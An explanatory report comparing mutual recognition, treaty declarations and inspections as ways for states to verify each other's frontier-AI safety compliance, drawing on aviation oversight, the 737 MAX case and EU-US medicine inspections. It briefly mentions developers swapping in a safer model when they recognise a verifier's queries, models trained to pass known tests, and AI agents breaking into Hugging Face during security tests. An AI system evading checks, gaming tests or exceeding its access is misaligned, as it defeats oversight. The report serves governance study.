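# Mutual recognition, treaty reporting and inspections as ways to assure international AI safety

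## How one country can gain confidence in another's AI safety

Governments that agree on safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need a way to know whether other governments follow them. States have faced this problem before with aircraft, medicines, nuclear material and missiles. They have dealt with it mainly by accepting the safety assessments of another country's regulator, requiring one another to report under a treaty, or sending inspectors. Each method is meant to provide assurance, which is one party's justified confidence that another party's safety claim is true or that the other party is following a rule.

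Verification is narrower than assurance. It means using evidence to check whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. Two allies whose regulators have worked together for decades may have considerable assurance with little verification, while rivals may distrust the results of even extensive checks. For AI, the rules mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

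### Why a government wants to see its rivals comply

Limits on AI hold back the country that adopts them, because testing delays a release and a bad result may stop it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. They add a reason that would apply even without rivalry. If careless development anywhere could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or could produce an AI system that nobody controls, a country that takes precautions alone weakens its own industry for little benefit, because it still faces the danger from other countries' systems.

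Firms that must follow a rule want their competitors to follow it too, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), and a government may decline to regulate its firms until it can see that rival countries regulate theirs. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could endanger the whole industry, wherever it happened and whoever caused it. Firms therefore have some interest in common rules, provided competitors can't secretly break them.

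A rough calculation shows how much confidence a government might need. Suppose that, compared with neither country holding back, country A would gain *g* if both it and country B did and lose *l* if only A did. If A thinks B will comply with probability *p*, A can expect to benefit from holding back when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, or *p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*). If the loss is nine times the gain, A has to be more than 90% sure that B will comply. The calculation leaves out the possibility that A might do even better by breaking the rule while B keeps it. In that case, confidence in B is not enough to keep A compliant, and B needs a way to catch A's violations. This is why the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists deterring deliberate violations as a function of verification, along with detecting them and letting honest parties demonstrate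 their compliance.

The argument applies mainly to expensive rules. Governments already regulate AI without waiting for each other. The Board notes that the EU, the US and China have all adopted laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety. A country needs no foreign partner to adopt a rule that protects its own citizens at a modest price. But a government will hesitate to act alone on an expensive rule, such as one that holds back a company's best model for months. Baker and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that lawmakers in both the US and China appeared to be retreating from more ambitious proposals for fear of falling behind the other. That fits the argument, though they also describe technology lobbyists who had been warning Congress that the US could fall behind.

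### Two countries and one rule

Suppose countries A and B agree that neither will let a company deploy a frontier model widely until tests have shown that the model's dangerous capabilities are manageable. One test might measure how much the model would help someone build a biological weapon. If the result is bad, the developer has to reduce the risk and test again before release.

B then announces that it is complying. For A to believe this, A has to believe four separate claims:

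1. The frontier models that B has declared are all the frontier models in B.
2. Somebody ran the required tests on them.
3. The tests were good enough to find the dangerous capabilities.
4. The model in deployment is the model that went through the tests.

Paperwork on B's declared models cannot establish the first claim, that B has no secret ones. B could train a secret model in a data centre that A knows about or in one that it doesn't. Large projects are easier for A to detect. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, because activity on that industrial scale leaves evidence to look for. Smaller projects largely escape the checks they describe.

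The second claim fails if B submits results from tests that never took place, or from tests on a weaker model. This is ordinary false reporting, and evidence can show whether it happened.

The third is harder to settle because it is partly a judgement. B may have run every test honestly and still have missed a dangerous capability. Baker and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, treating designing good rules and tests as a separate task from checking compliance, and they acknowledge that existing tests of both risks and safeguards are limited. That makes sense for their purpose, but A can't separate the two tasks. If the tests are poor, A could verify everything else perfectly and still learn only that B faithfully followed a poor procedure.

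As for the fourth claim, a developer can alter a model after the tests, or remove its safeguards with further training. A could easily test the public version itself, but Baker and colleagues describe several gaps in this check. A dishonest developer might recognise A's questions, perhaps by their internet address, and answer them with a safer model. A would also miss any large deployment that isn't public, such as a disinformation operation.

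If B means to cheat, it will look for the claim that A is worst at checking. If A would catch a faked test nine times in ten but a hidden model only twice in ten, B will hide a model, and A's real chance of detection is about 20%. Baker and colleagues use this weakest-link reasoning to judge whole verification systems. They divide the problem slightly differently from the way it is divided above, asking whether declarations are accurate, whether the declared work meets the rule, whether known data centres have undeclared uses, and whether hidden data centres exist.

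Even full compliance would not address some dangers, since the rule applies only to wide deployment. *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026), a Turkish-language article, describes how AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026 during internal security tests by their developer, OpenAI. A rule about release would not have applied to those agents, but a duty to report serious incidents might have.

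### What each mechanism offers

The main mechanisms differ in whose word or whose eyes A depends on.

| Mechanism | Definition | What A gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | An arrangement in which each country accepts the other's safety assessments in place of its own | B's word, backed by B's regulator |
| Declaration | A formal statement of facts that a treaty obliges a state to submit, such as a list of its facilities | B's word, backed by a legal duty |
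| Incident notification | A duty to tell other states or an international body about a serious event within a set time | B's word, backed by a legal duty, after something has gone wrong |
| Unilateral inspection | Inspection in one state by another state's own inspectors, whether or not the right is reciprocal | A's own observation |
| Multilateral inspection | Inspection by the staff of an international body on behalf of all parties | A third party's observation |

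Under mutual recognition, country A can be only as confident in the safety of country B's AI as it is in B's regulator. A competent regulator with real access to the developers may know far more about their tests than any foreign inspector could learn. But A has to believe that the regulator is free to report what it finds. This is least plausible when B's government is itself likely to be cheating, for example because it has a secret military model.

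A legal duty to declare makes a lie a breach of the treaty, though it does not ensure that declarations are true. It also gives country A a fixed statement to compare with whatever else it learns. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says bluntly that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight. But inspectors need declarations to check, and the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose starts with declarations and then verifies that they are correct and complete.

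Direct inspection by another country and inspection by a third party both have precedents in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states as a third party. A country can also learn something when another refuses inspection. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. That inference depends on the state having accepted a duty to cooperate. Without such a duty, it can cite its sovereignty as the reason for turning inspectors away.

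### Convincing others without giving secrets away

The evidence that would best convince country A is often what country B least wants to share. To confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested, A would like to examine its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. But anyone who copies a frontier model's weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. Training data and code would help A judge the tests, but they also give a developer its lead over competitors. Harack writes that states also fear other states will exploit vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems. For example, an inspector who learns how a data centre works may also learn how to attack it.

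Some declarations about AI are more sensitive than others. Baker and colleagues distinguish declarations about who owns large collections of AI chips from declarations about what the owners do with them, which would include weights and algorithms. Ownership declarations would mostly reveal where the chips are. An enemy could use that information to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more cautious, describing a "transparency-security tradeoff" that is most acute where even basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, could reveal other strategic information.

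A may not want B to read its tests. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain knowledge about them. Harack also observes that if B's developers know the questions beforehand, they can train a model to pass the test in a way that defeats its purpose. But B has reason to distrust a test that it can't read and that will run on its most valuable property.

The mechanisms require B to disclose different amounts. With mutual recognition, sensitive material need never leave B, because B's regulator examines it and gives A only a conclusion. This assumes that the regulator can see the material, but according to Harack, developers generally let outside evaluators query a model without examining its weights, algorithms or training data. A foreign inspector would be asking for access that many domestic evaluators do not have. Inspection requires the most disclosure,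 and human inspectors pose a particular problem because nobody can make them forget what they have seen. Technical methods that let A run agreed code on B's data and see only the result would reduce this exposure, though Harack would not rely on the present versions to keep state secrets from a power such as the United States or China.

How much B should show depends on the claim and on how much being wrong about it would hurt A. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly concludes from older agreements on sensitive information and technology that a state will share when it considers the risk of misuse tolerable compared with the benefits of the agreement.

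### The position in December 2026

In September 2026 a group of national leaders called for several of these mechanisms in an initiative led by Finland and Norway. The office of the President of Finland published the text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly meetings in New York. The signatories call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people who have enough access to assess the risks. They call on governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

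Independent evaluation would help country A judge whether country B's tests took place and whether they were any good. Shared reporting is a form of incident notification. The Call does not mention inspection, and it does not specify whether the proposed institution would send people to look for undeclared models or only study what states chose to submit.

The Call has no legal force, and someone would still have to enact the rules it describes as "mandatory". At publication, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it. France joined on 23 September, and two days later Perspektif counted 26 countries on the Norwegian government's list, including Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Türkiye. The Commission president's signature does not commit each EU member, and Italy and Poland were not on the list. The United Kingdom was also missing, although its prime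 minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The most important absentees were the United States and China, the main competitors in frontier AI. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised in general terms that managing the risks of advanced models requires international cooperation. A week after the Call, the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States saw no need for global controls, whereas China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. In November the Dutch government published a further text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which it classed as a diplomatic statement.

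No treaty in force appears to give a state or an international body the right to inspect AI developers. The leaders behind the Call asked UN members to explore an institution for verification, which would make little sense if one already had that power. Harack, writing in April 2026, treats an AI oversight treaty between the United States and China as a hypothetical. The audits that the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions rest on national or EU law. B's regulator may learn a great deal about B's developers from them, but A has no right to see the findings or check them.

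## Aviation safety: recognised certificates, unilateral assessments and international audits

Unlike AI, civil aviation has a treaty under which countries rely on one another's safety regulators, and established ways of checking whether that reliance is justified. The treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, also set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that adopts safety standards for international flights. National regulators, rather than ICAO, approve aircraft and license pilots. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while EU countries have pooled much of this work in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

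### Certificates that other countries have to accept

Article 33 of the Convention requires countries to recognise airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by an aircraft's country of registration. Aircraft and pilots therefore do not need new certificates for every country they fly into or over, as Sofema Aviation Services explains in *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention*. An airworthiness certificate certifies that an individual aircraft matches an approved design and is in a safe condition. When a Japanese airliner lands in Toronto, Canada relies on Japan's assurance of this, much as country A might rely on country B's assurance that a deployed AI model is the one that was tested.

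The duty to recognise another country's certificate applies only if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Article 33 does not specify who decides whether a country has met that condition, which leaves room for other countries to judge for themselves. Some have put the condition into their own law. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a similar system for AI, cites China's civil aviation law and an EU regulation as examples.

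Article 38 also requires a state to notify ICAO immediately if its rules or practices differ from an ICAO standard. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules to match has 60 days to report this, and ICAO informs the other states. A state may therefore depart from a standard as long as it does so openly. However, under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft or pilot that falls short of a standard has the shortfall noted on the certificate or licence and needs permission to enter another country.

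This works best for differences in written rules, which a government knows about and others could find by reading its laws. A regulator also departs from ICAO's standards if it has copied them into law but rarely inspects its airlines. It has little reason to report that and may not realise it is doing so.

### Borrowing another regulator's approval of a design

When a French airline buys an aircraft from Boeing and registers it in France, Article 33 does not let it rely on the American certificate. A European authority has to issue the certificate, and EASA has to approve the design. A full review of a new airliner takes years, and the FAA has already done one. Bilateral airworthiness agreements let the importing authority use much of that work.

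The agreement between the United States and the EU has been in force since 2011. The regulator on the designer's side carries out the full certification, and the other regulator then "validates" the result by issuing its own approval. The second regulator accepts many simple parts and minor changes without review. For a new airliner, it examines selected subjects, such as novel features or points where European and American rules differ, and relies on the first regulator's findings for the rest. EASA remains responsible for its own approval, so it can ask for more. The two sides also take part in some of each other's internal quality checks, which gives them continuing grounds for confidence. They rely on each other more than in medicines, where the EU and the US recognise each other's factory inspections but each decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

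### How the United States rates foreign regulators

For countries with less of a shared history, the FAA sends its own assessors. Its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, started in 1992, covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or carry a US airline's code on their flights (code-sharing). According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the programme examines whether a country can meet the international standards set by ICAO, and does not assess individual airlines. The assessors look at eight "critical elements" of oversight defined by ICAO, including aviation law, staff training, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems.

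The FAA gives the country a single rating, which is Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 1 country may seek US routes and code-share partners. According to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), before giving a Category 2 rating the FAA briefs the foreign regulator, gives it written findings and waits at least 15 days to hold a final discussion. A regulator that has fixed the problems by then can avoid the Category 2 rating.

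When the FAA downgrades a country's rating, that country's airlines face restrictions. After Costa Rica was downgraded following a 2018 assessment, its airlines could keep their existing US services but could not start new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. A Category 2 rating also restricts code-sharing. India was in Category 2 from January 2014 until 2015, when its airlines could not freely expand or change their US services, according to EconoTimes' *FAA’s Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026).

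Downgrades are now rare. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list of ratings from April of that year, has 84 entries, 80 of them in Category 1. The exceptions are Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of Eastern Caribbean states that share a regulator. This was still the latest published list in mid-November 2026, though the FAA had done further assessment work by then. *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) describes a five-day audit in Kazakhstan, which hopes for a Category 1 rating so that its airline Air Astana can fly to the United States. The FAA's assessment of India's regulator followed on 16–20 November, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA begins 5-day audit of DGCA’s safety oversight system* (2026). An official quoted by the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) said that the FAA had completed the audit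 and briefed senior Indian officials. The visit is only one step in the process, as India's previous assessment began with an audit in October 2021 and the FAA did not confirm the Category 1 rating until April 2023.

India opens its regulator's files to American officials because its airlines want access to the US market, though no treaty requires it to. This gives the FAA strong influence without an international inspectorate, but only over countries that care about flights to the United States.

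Ratings can also become outdated. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA concluded that its information about a country is unreliable two years after an assessment unless the two regulators have stayed in working contact. It wanted to remove inactive countries from the list after two years instead of four. It also planned to stop accepting a country's approvals under bilateral agreements once it had notified that country of concerns serious enough to prompt a reassessment. Bilateral agreements, the arrangement in aviation that relies most on trust, would then have depended directly on the FAA's checks. The FAA suspended the policy in August 2024 because of the questions it drew. The replacement proposed then keeps the two-year limit but omits the plan for bilateral agreements.

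### ICAO's audits

ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in 1999 and applies to every member state, wherever its airlines fly. ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members by the end of 2024, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The audits cover the same critical elements as the FAA's assessments, across areas such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation.

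Auditors work through a list of "protocol questions" derived from ICAO's standards and guidance. The 2020 edition had 790 of them, and ICAO raised the number to 851 in the 2024 edition. The auditors mark each question satisfactory or not satisfactory, and skip any that don't apply, such as questions about aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft. Where they cannot get enough evidence of compliance, they issue a finding. The state then has to correct the deficiency and prove it to ICAO before ICAO closes the finding. ICAO calls the overall score "effective implementation":

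effective implementation = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100%

A state that satisfies 560 of 700 applicable questions scores 80%. All questions count equally, so a gap in the paperwork can lower a state's score as much as a shortage of inspectors. To correct for this, ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety. It can also declare a "Significant Safety Concern" if a state seems unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft properly.

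ICAO publishes states' levels of compliance but cannot ban anyone's aircraft, so other governments impose the penalties. The FAA's 2022 policy, for instance, listed bad ICAO audit results among the reasons to reassess a country. An international body therefore does the broad survey, and a country with a large market imposes consequences for some of the results.

The scores suggest that countries find it easier to write rules than to apply them, so a country that judged foreign regulators by their laws alone would overrate them. In 2024 the global average was 78% for aviation legislation, 63% for surveillance and 57% for resolving safety issues. Between 2014 and 2024, scores for laws, organisation, staff and guidance rose by almost 10 percentage points on average. Scores for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues, which show whether a regulator acts, rose by less than 4.

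Audits on this scale are slow and need many skilled people. ICAO has trained more than 110 current auditors on its latest questions, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), but it carried out only 20 audits and other activities in 2025, with seven postponements. The completed activities produced 2,862 findings, while ICAO closed 985. At this pace, a state can wait many years between full audits. ICAO's new head of monitoring, Serkan Simitcioglu, said in July 2026 that ICAO clearly needed to explore time limits on old results, though it had made no decision.

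### Whether the checks made flying safer

The FAA's early assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the regulators examined. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, which the Federal Register statement presents as broad evidence that the programme works. Changes in the group of rated countries weaken this comparison. The FAA has removed inactive countries from the list since 2013, and a new country normally enters only when one of its airlines applies for US business. The ratings also cover only whether a regulator meets standards, so they don't show whether crashes have fallen.

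ICAO has better data on the same countries over time. The average score among 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, it found that 50 had improved, by 21 points on average, and 39 had declined, by an average of 15. ICAO interprets this as a positive effect of the programme. But more than two in five had got worse, which is evidence against the idea that a country stays fixed once audited, and a good reason to repeat audits.

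The number of fatal accidents fell far below ICAO's projection, which was based on the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 and the growth in traffic since. ICAO credits the audits only "together with other contributing factors", including better technology, and its chart cannot separate their effects. Trager and colleagues note that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Most of that period came before either programme existed, so the decline is better evidence about aviation as a whole than about checks on regulators.

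A better test would compare accident rates in countries that the FAA downgraded with those in similar countries that it did not. Even this would be difficult, because fatal airline accidents are so rare that a small country with poor oversight may go a decade without one, and because regulators tend to downgrade countries where others have already noticed problems.

There is more direct evidence that ratings influence governments. The German-language article *FAA-Herabstufung* reports that Mexico gave its aviation authority more money and 100 new staff to avert a downgrade. Malaysia regained Category 1 after what the FAA (2022) called a thorough review of its progress in improving oversight. More inspectors probably make flying safer, though how much safer is unknown.

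### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these checks are aimed mainly at weak regulators. Yet the most damaging failure of reliance on another country's regulator in recent decades involved the FAA, perhaps the most trusted regulator. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had given the MAX new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes a false reading triggered it repeatedly. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development and, with the FAA's agreement, left it out of the pilots' manual.

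American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to make safety findings on its behalf, partly because the company has more engineers and knows the design better. In the MAX programme, the FAA delegated much of the certification to Boeing staff, eventually including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to assess it independently.

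EASA and other regulators then validated the aircraft. They examined some subjects themselves but accepted many American findings, which in turn depended on Boeing's. Each step was reasonable if the one before it was sound, but the approvals from several countries provided little independent evidence that MCAS was safe. Neither an FAA-style assessment nor an ICAO audit would have been likely to catch the fault, since both check whether a regulator has suitable laws, staff and procedures, and ICAO auditors do not re-analyse an aircraft's flight-control software.

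This reliance broke down within days of the second crash, on 10 March 2019. China and Indonesia grounded the MAX on 11 March, while the FAA was telling other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and EASA acted on 12 March, and Canada followed on 13 March. The United States, which had the most information about the design, was among the last to act, grounding the aircraft a few hours after Canada. The regulators that acted earlier mostly had no better technical evidence than the FAA, but they had seen two similar crashes of a new aircraft and preferred not to wait. China, then in a trade dispute with Washington, may also have had other reasons.

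EASA changed its approach before it let the MAX fly again. It insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself instead of delegating the work to the FAA, and on a review of the flight controls beyond MCAS. It also carried out its own test flights. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, EASA in January 2021 and China only in December 2021. Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, said that Europe would do more independent reviews of American designs in future. The US Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' delegated staff. The bilateral agreement remained in place, and EASA still relies on the FAA but checks more of its work.

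### Certifying countries instead of AI companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) modelled on ICAO and on similar bodies that set standards for shipping and for preventing money laundering. It would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own regulators, and leave each of them to regulate its companies. To be certified, a jurisdiction would have to write the international standards into law and show that it could enforce them. The proposal covers only civilian AI and excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

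The standards might require each country to license companies that train large models, data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips, and the training of any model that needs more than a set amount of computing. That threshold might be 10<sup>24</sup> operations, for example, and would change as algorithms improved. The data centres would have to account for their chips and refuse unlicensed customers. Since a hidden project needs computing power from somewhere, this would help with country A's worry about models that B has not declared, but not if B's government were hiding the project in a military data centre.

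Certified countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. The IAIO might make these bans a condition of certification. Punishment would then happen by default unless governments organised to prevent it, whereas agreements usually rely on someone to organise the punishment, which every government would rather leave to another. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

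The main reason to certify countries is to keep the leading companies' methods secret. An international inspector who examined these companies closely enough to judge their safety would probably learn how to build their models. Under the proposal, domestic regulators would have access to the models, and the IAIO would assess those regulators. Countries too small to maintain a capable AI regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies directly. The leading AI states would presumably do their own monitoring.

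### How far the aviation comparison holds

ICAO's auditors can ask 851 questions because states have spent decades agreeing on what a competent aviation regulator does. Nobody could write an equally authoritative list for frontier AI today, since even government AI institutes struggle to make their test results comparable. Trager and colleagues allow for this by proposing the IAIO for when there is enough consensus on minimum standards. Trager, Kreps and Harack add in a later summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a very partial consensus, perhaps among a few major players, could be enough to begin. Three countries can agree on a test more easily than 193, but starting small does less to solve the technical problem of designing a test that finds the dangerous capabilities.

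Aviation standards also rest on a long record of accidents. Investigators work out why an aircraft crashed, and regulators change the rules for similar aircraft, many of which fly for decades. Frontier models are replaced within months, and the harms that worry governments most may have no precedent. Anti-money-laundering rules could be a closer comparison. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the international recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. An IAIO might likewise be able to show that more countries followed its rules, but not that the rules reduced the danger.

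The speed of AI development makes this worse. If the FAA's information about a regulator goes stale after two years in an industry as slow-moving as aviation, a certificate for an AI regulator would need renewing much sooner. India's last completed assessment took 18 months, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced. Trager and colleagues argue that an IAIO could revise its standards quickly, particularly if it were a private body or a public-private partnership instead of a UN agency. They also note that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month. But negotiating treaties and revising standards quickly would not shorten the audits.

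Enforcement at the border would also be harder for AI than for aircraft. An aircraft has to land, and officials can see whose it is. People can use an AI model over the internet, or a company can use it to design a product that shows no trace of it. To enforce a rule against goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains, customs officers would need to know which models engineers had used to design each component. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to evolve. A ban on chip exports seems much more practical, because chips are physical and few companies make the best ones.

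The FAA's ratings work because most countries need the American market more than the United States needs their airlines. This pressure would be harder to apply in AI, because the countries whose AI most needs checking, the United States and China, are also enormous markets. Trager and colleagues recognise that powerful states have more divergent interests in AI than in aviation, and that the system could unravel if a few key markets left. They suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for states with advanced nuclear technology. This might persuade those states to join, but it would also give them influence over the body meant to assess them.

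Even if every country joined, the 737 MAX points to a problem that would remain. Trager and colleagues observe that the expertise needed to set AI standards sits largely in a few private organisations. A domestic regulator would therefore be tempted to rely on developers as the FAA relied on Boeing, and other countries would rely on the regulator. An IAIO that assessed only laws, staffing and procedures could certify a country whose regulator had missed the equivalent of MCAS. The proposal partly addresses this by letting states run their own checks on foreign regulators and companies, following the FAA's example. Foreign experts could go further, as EASA did in response to the MAX, and re-examine a few of the riskiest features of each model. But they would then see some of the secrets that certification by country was designed to protect.

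The EU, the US and China now all have some form of AI safety audit, so part of what the proposal assumed has come about. The international part has progressed much less. The signatories of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models want UN members to explore an institution that would set standards and check compliance, much as the IAIO would. But the signatories did not propose to shut uncertified countries out of their markets, and the United States, whose market would matter most to such a threat, did not sign.

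## Medicine factories: how the EU and the US came to accept each other's inspections

Aviation regulators have had a treaty duty to recognise each other's certificates since 1944. For medicines, the EU and the United States had to create such a duty themselves. They first agreed to accept each other's factory inspections in 1998, but the arrangement did not cover every EU country until 2019. The 1998 version failed and the second version worked, so comparing them helps show what mutual recognition requires.

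### What the inspectors check

A medicine that is safe as designed can still hurt people if a factory makes it badly. In December 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began investigating contaminated eye drops that had caused drug-resistant infections. Some of the infected patients lost vision and some died. FDA inspectors found that the factory had not followed procedures for keeping microbes out, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress.

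Inspectors check whether a factory follows "good manufacturing practice", the set of controls that ensures each batch has the right identity, strength, quality and purity. They look at raw materials, equipment, production, packaging and laboratories, and at how the company handled batches that went wrong. Some visits take place before a new drug is approved or after a complaint, but the EU-US agreement mainly covers routine visits to factories whose products are already on sale.

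Each regulator used to inspect factories itself because it had to enforce its own country's law on every medicine sold there, wherever it was made. A German plant that supplied both markets could therefore expect both German and American inspectors. The FDA acknowledged in *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) that the two sides sometimes inspected the same plant in the same year, even if it had a strong record. These repeat visits took up the time of scarce staff. In the 2019 fiscal year, the FDA had about 4,200 plants on its list and carried out about 1,700 inspections.

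### Why the 1998 agreement stalled

Under the medicines part of the 1998 agreement, the *Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)*, the two sides' systems would count as equivalent if they were similar enough for each side to judge from the other's reports whether a factory had met its legal requirements. The two sides did not have to inspect in the same way.

The EU and the US were to begin recognising each other's inspections only after a three-year transitional period, in which they would decide whether their systems were equivalent. The European Commission called this decision the annex's "cornerstone" in *EC-USA MRA, Sectoral Annex on Good Manufacturing Practices (GMP)*. But the two sides never fully implemented the annex.

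Later events suggest some reasons. Three years was probably too short, since the assessments took about five years when the two sides tried again. The FDA also lacked important legal powers until 2012, when Congress authorised it to recognise inspections by capable foreign regulators. The same law let the FDA share trade secrets from its inspections with foreign governments without first getting the company's written consent. Before that, European regulators would presumably have had to rely on incomplete reports or wait for each company to agree.

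The new law left some issues unresolved. In April 2017, a month after the EU and the US announced a replacement annex, Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) reported that they were still working out how to handle confidential information and recognise each other's competence.

### What the 2017 replacement changed

The new text, which the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published as the *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*, narrowed what each side had to accept. A regulator that accepts a foreign inspection report relies on the report's factual findings but still decides how to respond. If French inspectors find mould in a syringe-filling room, the FDA accepts that finding, but it can block imports from the factory even if France only orders a clean-up.

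Under the annex, recognition would start on 1 November 2017 only if the FDA had assessed at least eight EU countries' authorities by then. If it had not assessed all 28 by 15 July 2019, the whole annex would lapse, provided that the European authorities had submitted their paperwork on time. The United States also had a commercial reason to finish, because importers in the EU had to retest batches of American medicines until the FDA had recognised every EU authority for human medicines.

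### The equivalence assessment, step by step

An equivalence assessment is a review of whether another country's regulator is competent and strict enough for its results to be accepted. The FDA calls its version a "capability assessment". Both sides used the same seven criteria, which cover an authority's legal powers, handling of conflicts of interest, risk assessment, factory oversight, resources, inspectors' skills, and ability to act against bad medicines.

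The EU had only one regulator to assess, the FDA. It compared American manufacturing rules with its own and audited the agency. The FDA's task was much larger because each EU country has its own authority. These authorities share common rules under EU law but have some discretion in applying them, so the FDA also reviewed each country's legislation.

The FDA could build on the audits that European authorities already made of one another, which it sent experts to observe from 2014. The auditors used 78 indicators based on those of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a group of more than 50 regulators, including the FDA, that develops common inspection standards. During each audit, they accompanied the country's inspectors to a factory, so the FDA's observers could see the inspectors at work. By contrast, audits of laws, staff and procedures alone would probably have missed the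 Boeing 737 MAX's fault.

Each authority then sent the FDA the audit report, any corrections it had made, four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors responsible, its written procedures and a list of its factories. The FDA had these documents translated and gave itself 70 days after that to decide. It had two assessment teams, so it could handle only two countries at a time.

The FDA examined conflicts of interest separately, because a skilled inspector with a stake in a drug company might still overlook a problem. A senior official at each authority had to sign a questionnaire about such conflicts. Before sharing trade secrets, the FDA also had to certify that the other government had the legal authority and demonstrated ability to protect them, and get its written promise to do so.

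Recognition then came one authority at a time, and sometimes only in part. The list in the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* limits Slovakia's recognition for human medicines to inspections of certain active ingredients for drugs taken by mouth. Malta's recognition excludes sterile and biological products, among others. Partial recognition let the FDA rely on an authority only for the work it did well.

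The EU accepted the FDA as equivalent in June 2017. The FDA recognised its first eight authorities on the deadline, 1 November, and had recognised 20 by the end of November 2018. Germany, the EU's most populous country, was not recognised until 26 June 2019. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) lists Slovakia last, on 11 July, four days before the annex would have lapsed. The 28 decisions took 20 months. The FDA completed each group by the date in the annex, so the deadlines probably helped.

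Veterinary medicines needed another round of assessments, even in countries where the same authority handles both human and veterinary medicines. The FDA recognised 16 authorities for veterinary medicines in May 2023 and completed the last assessments on 29 May 2026. In June 2026 the agreement still didn't cover human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma, although the annex had called for a discussion by July 2022 about including them.

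### How much work recognition saved

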